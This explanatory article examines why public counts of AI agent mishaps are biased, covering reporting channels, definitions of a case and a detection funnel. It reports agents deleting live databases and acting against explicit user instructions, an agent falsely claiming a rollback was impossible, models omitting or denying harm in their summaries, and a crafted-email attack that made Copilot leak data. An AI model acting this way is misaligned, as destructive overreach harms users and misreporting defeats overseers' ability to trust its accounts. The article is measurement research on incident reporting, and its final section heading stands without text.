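# Underreporting and ascertainment bias in counts of AI agent mishaps

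## What does a count of agent mishaps measure?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes delete data, break services or contact people when nobody wanted them to. No authority keeps a full tally of these mishaps. Public counts come mostly from news stories, forum posts and the databases that volunteers and researchers build from them, so the totals depend on what people talk about as well as on what agents do.

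In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. The founder's post about it drew more than 6.8 million views (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*), and the hosting company restored the data. Another person posted on a forum for users of Replit, a platform where an agent builds software to order, that every table in a database was empty after the agent had reorganised it. That thread, *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, drew a handful of likes and a few friendly replies. The user had copies elsewhere and lost nothing irreplaceable. A third user who restored the same deletion from a backup and went back to work would leave no public trace.

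All three are mishaps, meaning events in which an agent's action causes loss or disruption that its user did not want, whether or not anyone reports them. If a permission check had stopped the command, or the user had undone it in time, the event would have been a near miss. The command is a tool call, a single action that an agent requests through a tool, such as a shell command or a database query. If any record of the unreported cases exists, it is in logs, which store what the user asked and what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists such activity logs among the evidence an investigator needs. Some logs stay with the deployer, the person or organisation that put the agent to work. Some usage data, called telemetry, is also sent automatically to the company that runs the product.

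### Three factors in one number

Most of what follows rests on one identity:

**expected reported count = exposure × mishap rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a mishap could occur, such as the number of agent sessions or tool calls. The mishap rate is the number of mishaps per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a mishap of a given kind is included in a given count, so it depends on both the mishap and the count. A deleted database may be almost certain to appear in the hosting company's logs but have almost no chance of appearing in a newspaper. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three quantities for AI harms in general, and argues that raw counts from any source mix them.

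Suppose the use of agents doubles in a year while the chance of a mishap per use halves. Over the same year, journalists take an interest, and the chance that a mishap is reported rises from 1% to 3%. The count of reported mishaps would be expected to triple, even though the actual number of mishaps stayed the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (agent sessions) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
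| Mishap rate (per session) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × ½ |
| Mishaps that happen | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 3% | × 3 |
| Expected reported count | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The count rises from 10 to 30 even though each session is half as risky and the number of mishaps is unchanged. The same rise could occur if agents became three times as dangerous, or if people used them three times as much. The count alone can't show which happened, because it depends on the number of sessions, the risk per session and the share of mishaps that are reported, all of which are unknown.

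Dividing the counts by the number of sessions does not correct for underreporting. The reported rate rises 50%, from 1 to 1.5 per million sessions, even though the true mishap rate has halved. The reported rate is the mishap rate multiplied by the probability that a mishap is reported, and usage data cannot separate the two.

The mishap rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If agents take on longer jobs, each session contains more tool calls, and mishaps per session can rise while mishaps per tool call fall. A firm deciding whether to hand over a whole task needs the rate per session, while an engineer comparing two versions of a model may need the rate per call.

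The identity gives an expected count, and the actual count varies around it by chance. If mishaps enter the count independently of one another, a count with an expected value of 10 will usually fall between 4 and 16. A small change in a small count is therefore very weak evidence that any of the three factors has changed.

If the reporting probability stays constant, it cancels when one year's count is divided by another's, and the ratio reflects only exposure and mishap rate. Mengesha and colleagues depend on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than absolute totals. But constant reporting is a strong assumption for a technology in the news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, describes two opposite pressures on the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose contributors submit mostly press articles. More public attention brings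 in more reports, but each failure attracts less coverage as AI systems become routine. According to the proposal, underreporting probably dominates heavily.

Mengesha and colleagues also work through a real case, though it concerns chatbots and not agents with tools. They asked how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support over them. From OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of user numbers, they put the number of conversations with such responses at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. The total number of conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from about 60% to 33%.

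Over the same two years, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. These counts rose sixfold and nearly tenfold, while the estimated harm less than doubled and the risk per conversation fell.

The estimate extrapolates ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the team's uncertainty model assigned only a 59% weight to the conclusion that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell. Still, only a very large error would reconcile the estimated harm with a tenfold rise.

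### Underreporting and ascertainment bias

Underreporting is the share of mishaps that a given count misses. In the invented example it is 99% in the first year and 97% in the second. Epidemiologists often use the word more narrowly. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) use "underreporting" only for infected people who see a doctor but are missing from the official statistics, and "under-ascertainment" for those who never seek care.

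In their illustration, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, and 55% of those cases reach the authorities. About 30% of infections are therefore counted, so 1,000 reports represent about 3,400 infections. A reporting probability is usually a product of this kind, and for agents the steps run from someone noticing the damage to someone publishing it. Underreporting, in the broader sense that suits agents, includes the losses at every step.

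A count that misses most mishaps can still be used to compare their causes, provided it misses a similar share of each. Suppose that in one year excessive permissions cause 1,000 mishaps, mostly dramatic deletions, and misread instructions cause 4,000, mostly small unwanted edits. If 1% of each reaches the count, the totals are 10 and 40. Both are far too low, but they correctly show that misread instructions cause four times as many mishaps. If instead 5% of the first kind and 0.5% of the second reach the count, the totals are 50 and 20, and a safety team that set its priorities by the count would start with the rarer problem.

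This second problem is ascertainment bias, the distortion that arises when some kinds of mishap are more likely than others to be found and recorded. Collecting more reports through the same channels doesn't correct it, because even if both totals grew tenfold, their order would still be wrong.

The idea of ascertainment bias comes from medical genetics. In 1902 the physician Archibald Garrod published data on families with alkaptonuria, a rare inherited disorder. Two healthy parents who both carry the gene have a one-in-four chance of an affected child at each birth, so 12 of the 48 children in his families would be expected to have the disorder, but 19 did. Memorial University's *Ascertainment Bias in Genetic Pedigree Analysis* attributes the excess to Garrod having met the families as a doctor, which meant that each had at least one affected child. His data left out carrier couples with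 no affected children, who make up nine in sixteen of the carrier couples with two children. The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg was the first to explain the effect. Wellcome Collection's *Genetics* catalogue lists a 1934 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher that uses the word "ascertainment" in its title, *The effect of methods of ascertainment upon the estimation of frequencies*.

The distortion can be large. Paterson, Seok and Vieland (2023), in *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants*, simulated pairs of siblings in which at least one carried a rare gene variant and had the disease. The true chance that the variant made a carrier ill was 50%, but estimates that ignored how the families had entered the sample averaged between 86% and 89%.

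Medical researchers have since widened the term. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* applies it wherever doctors watch one group more closely than another, or record the same outcome differently. Similarly, a company that logs every tool call its agents make will find more mishaps than a company that logs none, so it will look worse.

A problem similar to Garrod's already appears in data on agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents and related systems from 2022 to 2026. Among the records where a generative AI system itself acted, 8% of those about assistants involved real harm to somebody, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference alone doesn't show that autonomy makes systems more dangerous.

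But the two groups' records entered the registry in different ways. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 came from people who reported a vulnerability or staged a demonstration, compared with only 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. The remaining records began with attacks or failures in the field, and harm occurred in 6 of 7 for assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous agents. With so few records, no difference is visible. Kumar and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about autonomy from the pattern. Even the high shares of harm among field events are probably partly due to selection, since people have little to write about when an attack fails or a safeguard stops a command.

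### What counts as a case

Everything so far assumes that people agree on what they are counting. They do not, and the choice moves the total as much as any change in agents could. The registry that Kumar and colleagues built makes this unusually easy to see, because they label each record by who acted, how the event came out and whether anybody suffered from it. One search produced all of these totals:

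| What counts as a case | Total |
|---|---|
| Every candidate found, duplicates included | 602 |
| Distinct records after merging duplicates | 487 |
| Only records with real harm to somebody | 184 |
| Of those, only where a generative AI system itself acted | 81 |
| Of those, only where no attacker triggered the event | 34 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they suit different purposes. A security team that wants to know which weaknesses exist needs the count of 487. Someone asking how often agents cause damage unprompted should start from the 34. Using 487 for that purpose would overstate the known cases fourteenfold.

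Much of the gap between recorded events and realised harm comes from vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, which supply 285 of the registry's 487 records but only 5 of the 184 with realised harm. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Kumar and colleagues keep the event in the registry but do not class it as realised harm, because nobody documented a customer loss. A count that includes such records rises when more researchers look for vulnerabilities.

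Deletions that are later reversed are harder to classify. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) treats that case as an incident with realised harm. A rule that required permanent loss would exclude it, because the data was restored. The OECD's label seems better, since the company's customers still went through a 30-hour outage. The support forum of Railway, the hosting company in that case, has less clear examples. In *Major postgres issue stemming from outage and agent mess ups*, jeffreymachlin described an agent that deleted and recreated a database service, which left the data intact on its disk but out of the owner's reach. The disruption meets the definition of a mishap, but a database of lost data would leave it out.

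Whether a blocked command counts as a mishap depends on whose definition is used. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", so a near miss can qualify. The OECD separates incidents, which lead to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. Under its definitions, a blocked deletion would be at most a hazard.

Whether a mistake causes a mishap or a near miss can also change without any change in the agent. Abdelwahab wrote for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that, until the PocketOS deletion, the company's API erased data volumes immediately and permanently. Users now have 48 hours to undo a deletion. An agent that makes the same mistake today may cause only a near miss, which lowers the mishap rate even though the agent is no more careful.

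For that reason, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits the rate again, into the probability that a system fails and the probability that a failure leads to harm. Measuring the first probability in live use requires a log of the failures that a person or a control caught before they took effect. Public databases contain few such failures, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report when a control works.

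Some reports describe mishaps that may never have happened. In May 2026, a Railway customer wrote that the company's agent had erased a database with no backup (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's automated reply pointed out that the customer's screenshots marked both changes as discarded, so the data should still be there. The customer never answered, and the forum software later closed the thread as solved. A researcher who goes by post titles would record a destroyed database, while one who accepts the automated reply would record a near miss or nothing. Only the project's logs could show which record is correct.

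## How do agent mishaps come to light?

The disputed Railway complaint is public only because the company runs an open support forum. If the customer had sent a private ticket, nobody outside Railway could have asked whether the database was really gone. People who know about a mishap choose whether and where to report it, and that choice determines who can read the report and what evidence comes with it.

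| Channel | Who speaks | What they can show | What they stand to gain or lose | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral post | The victim | Screenshots, the command, the agent's explanation | Help and attention, at the price of public blame | Anyone |
| Issue tracker or product forum | A user | Error messages, version numbers, the steps before the loss | Advice or a fix, but private details may slip out | Anyone who looks there |
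| Private support ticket | A customer | Account details and exact times | The data, sometimes for a fee | The company's staff |
| Post-mortem | The deployer or a vendor | Internal records, the design of the system | Trust, at the price of admitting a fault | The public, or staff only |
| Leak to a journalist | An employee, usually unnamed | Internal documents, first-hand knowledge | Pressure for change, at the risk of a job | The journalist's readers, who rarely see the documents |
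| Security disclosure | An outside researcher | A demonstration that others can repeat | Credit, payment or clients | Anyone, usually after a fix |

One mishap can pass through several of these channels, and the account of it often changes on the way.

### Posts by victims

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in subscription software, tested Replit's agent and described the test on X. According to Fortune, the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze, when nothing on the live system was supposed to change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, improvements to rollback (which returns a system to an earlier state) and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching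 code.

Lemkin recovered the data himself, after the agent had wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. That claim was the one part of the agent's explanation that he could easily test. Victims like to post these explanations because they read like confessions, but the agent writes them after the event. A screenshot of one is therefore rather weak evidence of what happened, though it is good evidence that the agent wrote the text.

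The PocketOS post also relied on a confession, but it included better evidence, the command that had deleted the data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, printed both in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent running in the coding program Cursor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had hit a login problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the live database and the backups that Crane could see. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned readers about the agent's apology, since such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. That caution doesn't apply to the command, which Railway later confirmed.

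The agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April 2026, although news reports disagree about the date. In his long post of Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". He also mentioned a Railway announcement of 23 April, "the day before our incident". Leib calls Sunday 26 April the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

Crane openly sought publicity. He asked reporters to message him, invited other customers of Cursor and Railway to come forward, and warned that more companies would suffer the same loss unless the story got coverage. The story did get attention, which also brought him some blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes his reply to a critic who thought he was faulting everyone except PocketOS. Crane said that his company had made a mistake in keeping a production key on a computer and had admitted this to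 its customers, but that the vendors had sold safeguards that did not exist.

William Baude holds a named chair in law and is also a podcaster and blogger, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Academic Faculty*. In November 2026 he asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the deletion to 4 November. Two days later, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that Baude had shared the story as a public service announcement and had recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. The deletion apparently did almost no lasting damage, but by 9 November the Saudi daily Al Watan had covered it in Arabic, in *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026).

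A post by someone less prominent can also spread, but it may leave little evidence to check. On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described a developer's Reddit post about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post had disappeared from Reddit by the time the article was published.

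According to Cross, the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, and the cause was a Windows directory junction. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a program that deletes a junction's contents can delete the original files. This explanation is plausible, but the post is gone and readers have only retellings of it. It is also unclear whether the developer got the files back.

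### Does publicity bring the data back?

Crane's case looks at first like a clear example of publicity doing the work of a support desk. The order of events fits:

- **Friday 24 April:** The agent deletes the volume. Within ten minutes Crane tags Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions on X. Cooper replies that this should not be possible.
- **Saturday 25 April:** More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still can't tell Crane whether recovery is possible. He publishes the long post, which goes viral.
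- **Sunday 26 April:** Crane announces that Cooper has messaged him and that the data is back.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the last message with the date 27 April, probably because of a time zone difference. On either date, the recovery came after the viral post. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure, as Leib reported.

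If the restoration itself took 30 minutes, most of the wait was for something else, such as getting the case to a person who knew that the backups existed. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, but Abdelwahab explained for the company that the old part of the interface the agent had called made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The publicity probably did speed up the recovery, because a viral post is a good way to reach a chief executive on a weekend.

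A quiet request might have worked. Railway's staff may have been working on the case before Saturday, and no outsider has seen the correspondence. Crane's first appeal was also public, so the comparison is between a public message that few people noticed and one that millions saw, and it is weak evidence about private tickets.

Alexey Grigorev lost a similar database and also found his backups missing, but he got everything back before he told the public. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose courses have drawn more than 100,000 learners. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists. He recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that this record was still on his old laptop, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. He told the agent to remove the duplicates and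 copied the old record across. The agent unpacked it and ran a command that destroys everything on the record, which now included the live course platform and two and a half years of students' work.

The deletion happened at about 11 p.m. Around midnight, Grigorev paid his hosting company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for a higher tier of support. By about 12.30 a.m., AWS staff had confirmed that they had a snapshot he could not see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. On 6 March, dsr12 (2026) shared Grigorev's account on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the title *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*. This was too late for publicity to have played any part in the recovery.

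| Case | Loss | How the data came back | Part played by publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | July 2025 | Lemkin recovered it himself | None in the recovery, but Replit announced product changes |
| DataTalks.Club | 26 February 2026 | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after a paid request | None |
| PocketOS | 24 April 2026 | Railway restored its backups | Probably made it faster |
| 48,218 files | September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
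| Baude's notes | November 2026 | Dropbox's stored versions | None apparent |

Only one of the five cases supports the idea that publicity works as customer support. Its effect on products is easier to see. Masad announced changes for all of Replit's users, and Railway closed the route that the PocketOS agent had taken. Such changes give victims a decent reason to speak up even after their data is safe, as Baude and Grigorev both did.

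Most of the replies came from companies that held the data or ran the platform. Tom's Hardware noted after the PocketOS recovery that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement. Anthropic had also not answered Fortune's questions about Grigorev's case when *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) was published. Unlike a hosting company, which can restore a volume, a model provider usually has no data to restore.

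### Forums and issue trackers

An issue tracker is a list, often public, where users and developers record faults in a program. People who post there, or on a vendor's forum, usually want a fix rather than publicity. Their readers know the product, so a good report gives the version, the instruction given to the agent and the steps that led to the loss. Posting carries little risk for the writer, although a pasted log can expose file names or passwords.

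Crane's post drew on these less publicized reports. In one case from December 2025, a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran further commands that deleted files and stopped processes. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the program enforced its planning mode. The vendor's admission makes this stronger evidence than most viral posts offer. Crane also pointed to several other users on Cursor's forum whose agents had taken destructive steps against explicit instructions.

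Threads of this kind are dated and stay in one place, so they suit bulk searches, but they are harder to turn into a count. Several people may report one bug, or one person may report it in two places. A user may describe a deletion and never return to mention that a backup reversed it an hour later. Thread labels aren't reliable either, as the disputed Railway deletion showed. To count the mishaps, somebody would have to read each thread and often ask the writer for more information.

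Such a search would also mostly find reports from people who know about issue trackers. A developer whose agent ignores a setting may well file a bug report, but a law professor whose lecture notes disappear is more likely to call the university's IT desk or tell other professors.

### Support tickets

A private support ticket is the natural first step for someone who wants their data back and doesn't want attention. The ticket is also likely to contain the best evidence a victim can supply, because the company can match the account and time to its own records. But the ticket stays inside the company. Grigorev's exchange with AWS is public only because he described it.

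Grigorev's account also shows that customers don't have equal access to technical support. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explained that his existing plan did not let him open a technical ticket, only talk to what was basically a sales desk. He upgraded, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got an answer in 40 minutes. Customers who can't or won't pay have to try a forum, post in public or give up, and if they give up, the only record is in the logs.

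The number of support tickets that describe agent mishaps is unknown. Companies seldom publish how many support requests they receive, let alone how many concern an agent's actions. The public cases could be one in ten of those that reach support desks or one in ten thousand, and the public cases alone are not enough to tell which. Outsiders also don't know what share of the customers who report mishaps to support recover their data, which matters a great deal for judging the harm.

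Even a company willing to publish a count of agent mishaps might struggle to produce one. Abdelwahab explained that Railway's system handled the PocketOS deletion the same way it would have handled a command from a person or an automated script, because the request carried a valid token. A support ticket about such a deletion looks like any other accidental deletion ticket unless the customer mentions an agent and the support engineer records that in a searchable form.

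The tickets also go to different companies. Grigorev turned to AWS and Crane to Railway, though both agents ran on Anthropic's models. A count of Anthropic's tickets could miss both cases, and a count of the hosting companies' tickets would miss Baude, who needed only an earlier version of his files. Adding up all the companies' figures would overcount, because some victims complain to two or three vendors about the same loss.

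### Post-mortems

A post-mortem is a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Software companies write many for internal use. The public ones are often the most informative documents in this field, because the companies know things that the victims could not.

Railway's post about PocketOS corrected Crane's account and added to it. Crane had written that every Railway token carried full powers and that no narrower kind was available. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens did exist, but conceded that the creation process had not made the right choice obvious. He also disclosed that the 48-hour undo window had already existed on Railway's dashboard, which Crane could hardly have known from the outside. This changes the diagnosis, because the safeguard existed but the agent had used a route that lacked it.

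The post was also partly commercial. Abdelwahab opened by assuming that readers had seen the story on X or Hacker News, and later recommended Railway's own agent and its official connection for other companies' agents. The day before, Cooper had promoted a coming product called Guardrails and remarked that it should be very topical. This doesn't make the technical account false, but it suggests that a company has more reason to publish a post-mortem when the event is already famous, since publishing one about a deletion nobody has heard of mainly draws attention to the fault.

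Grigorev deployed the agent himself, and in his post-mortem he took the blame for letting it run commands without approval and never fully testing his backups. Some readers strongly agreed, including one on Hacker News who called it "insane" to look at a plan after the agent had started to carry it out. Others thanked him for his honesty. Writing about the failure also suits his work as an engineering teacher, and he told readers about his courses and workshops in the same issue of his newsletter.

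These documents also tend to include how the incident ended, which shorter accounts omit. Grigorev's post on X, reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, describes the wiped database and the missing snapshots, then refers readers to the newsletter for the rest. Anyone who read only the post would think the students' work was gone. The AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* also describes Grigorev's loss of two and a half years of data without mentioning that AWS restored it.

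Coverage of the PocketOS incident was similarly distorted. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data of the preceding months, which matches Crane's first post but not his later one. The later account is more credible because Crane and Railway, who had been at odds, both agreed that the data was back. A researcher who codes severity from the first articles would wrongly record permanent losses in both cases.

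### The AWS outage and the limits of a leak

When a large company deploys an agent and the damage stays mostly within its own systems, people outside the company may have nothing to post about. In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to examine their costs went down in one region. The public learned that an AI agent was involved two months later, on 20 February 2026, from the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

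Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Several employees described a second disruption in recent months, which three of them linked to an older Amazon assistant called Q Developer. In both cases, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee called the outages small but entirely foreseeable. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it.

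In a public statement the next day, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company said the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, so it accepts that they were involved and disputes only the blame. Blame doesn't affect a count of mishaps, because an agent's unwanted action counts whether the fault lies with the model or with whoever gave it too much access. If Kiro did delete the environment, the December outage was a mishap on either account. Grigorev's case would also count, even though he blames himself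 entirely.

The second disruption is harder to classify. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances" the cause was user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its public statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. These statements can both be true if something went wrong internally and no customer noticed. But a database compiled from the newspaper would include two events, while one compiled from the public statement would include one, or none if it excluded user error.

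Amazon also said that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company offered this as a sign that the event was minor, which it may well have been. It is also a rare published figure on support requests. If the newspaper is also right about the duration, a 13-hour outage generated no inquiries. Even a complete archive of customers' tickets would then miss some mishaps, including ones serious enough for an internal post-mortem.

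Another dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to Nolan, CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The edit may have corrected an error in an early draft, or it may have been an attempt to protect the company's reputation. Readers can't tell which without the drafts and the reasons for the change.

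Amazon responded that only one of these incidents had involved AI tools, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, a person took the action, not an agent, so the event might count as a failure involving AI but not as an agent mishap.

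Leaks can expose events that a company would otherwise keep private, but the details are hard to confirm. The employees who spoke about Kiro had their own reasons for doing so, since some doubted the company's target of having 80% of its developers use AI for coding at least once a week. They also took a risk that a victim posting on X does not take. An engineer at another company told Fortune about poor-quality AI-written code only on condition of anonymity, because the employer had not authorised staff to speak to the press.

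### Disclosures by security researchers

Security researchers can find flaws in agents before anyone suffers a loss. They look for ways an attacker could make an agent leak data or run a harmful command, test them on systems they control, and usually tell the vendor before they publish. A successful disclosure brings credit, sometimes a payment, and often clients for the researcher's firm. Because other people can repeat the demonstration, the technical evidence tends to be better than a victim's screenshots.

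The Copilot flaw became public through disclosure. Disclosures are skewed towards attacks, though, because vendors reward people for finding vulnerabilities. There is less reward for showing that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder when no attacker is involved.

The same methods could still help with accidents. Anyone with a Windows computer can create a directory junction inside a test folder, ask an agent to clear that folder and see whether the files the junction links to survive. A repeatable failure would make the vanished Reddit post more believable, though it couldn't confirm that the developer lost 48,218 files in September.

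## Why are publicised cases a biased sample?

An agent that wipes a live database and an agent that quietly changes a figure in a spreadsheet have both caused a mishap, but the second event is far less likely to become public. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. A mishap has to pass all six to become an incident record, which is one entry in a database of reported events. They had AI harms of every kind in mind, but the filters suit agents well:

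| Filter | What has to happen | Likely to pass | Likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | A live website goes down | One wrong figure in a long report |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as the cause | The agent's command is still on the screen | The change appears under an employee's login |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | The user takes screenshots | The user closes a session without saving it |
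| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A founder posts on X | An engineer has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | English-language news covers it | It stays in a thread on a small forum |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Data loss with a clear victim | A blocked command, if only actual harm counts |

Each filter acts only on what the earlier ones let through, so the pass rates multiply.

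### A worked example

Suppose that in one year agents wipe 1,000 databases and make 100,000 silent wrong edits, such as a changed price or a dropped line in a contract. Suppose also that every report the incident database picks up fits its scope. All the numbers are invented.

| | Wiped databases: pass rate | Number left | Silent wrong edits: pass rate | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishaps that happen | | 1,000 | | 100,000 |
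| Detection | 0.95 | 950 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 855 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 770 | 0.3 | 900 |
| Disclosure | 0.05 | 38 | 0.005 | 4.5 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The edits are 100 times as common, but the database ends up with about 19 records of deletions and probably none of edits. The expected number of edit records is 0.09, so the chance of having none is about 91%.

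Five filters together make a wiped database about 21,000 times as likely as a wrong edit to enter the count. Wiped databases pass detection 9.5 times as often as wrong edits, attribution and recording 3 times as often each, disclosure 10 times and capture 25 times. Repairing one filter would therefore change little. If users noticed every wrong edit, the expected number of records would rise tenfold, but only to 0.9.

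A wiped database is usually worse than a wrong edit, so a safety team might reasonably care more about the 19 deletions. But the team can only make that choice if it knows the edits exist. A wrong price that customers pay for months can also cost more than a wiped database that is restored from a backup the next day.

Real pass rates for agents are unknown. There is some experimental evidence on detection, while the evidence on the later filters is mostly indirect.

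### Noticing the damage

When an agent takes down a live service, customers complain within minutes. Other losses stay hidden for longer. Apple's iCloud, for example, can move files off a computer and leave empty placeholders behind. An agent that reorganises such a folder may copy the placeholders and delete the originals, leaving files that look organised but are empty. The owner might not find out until they open one.

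That mishap comes from a real user's bug report. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, along with many other publicised cases, to see whether current models would make the same mistakes. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, each ran the placeholder task three times and destroyed the files every time.

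A user who relies on the agent's own summary may also miss the harm. In the rebuilt cases, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

People can also overlook a dangerous action that the software shows them in advance. Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people catch dangerous commands at this step. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

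Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk. People might read prompts more carefully when an agent is working on their own live database, or less carefully after months of harmless prompts, so the result could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish it, because the company was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

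More importantly for the detection filter, the study measured whether people approved a command, not whether they noticed damage afterwards, so the 13.6% is not an estimate of the funnel's detection rate. Someone who approves the deletion of a live database without reading the prompt will still learn about it when the site goes down. The study does suggest that many people who later discover a loss will have approved the command that caused it and won't remember doing so.

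### Identifying the cause

When someone finds a file missing after three weeks, they may have deleted it themselves, a colleague may have moved it, the backup software may have failed, or an agent may have removed it. System logs don't always identify the cause. Railway's system, for instance, treated the PocketOS deletion like any other request with a valid token.

Even when the facts of an incident are widely known, the explanation can leave out the agent's part in it. Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In these 62, the agent typically did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard. In their reconstruction of the Replit deletion, the hazard was a set of software tests connected to the live database, which would have erased the same data if a person had run them.

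An engineer could therefore fairly describe such a deletion as a configuration mistake. It would still meet the definition of an agent mishap, but a search for AI failures would not find it. Amazon described its December outage as user error, and such a search might have missed that outage too if employees had not told a newspaper about Kiro.

The next filter is recording, which requires evidence that lasts. The Reddit post about 48,218 deleted files, for example, has vanished. Wang and colleagues found that the reports that do survive seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the output that the agent saw just before the harmful step. Such reports can be enough to establish that data disappeared, but not why.

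### Reasons to keep quiet

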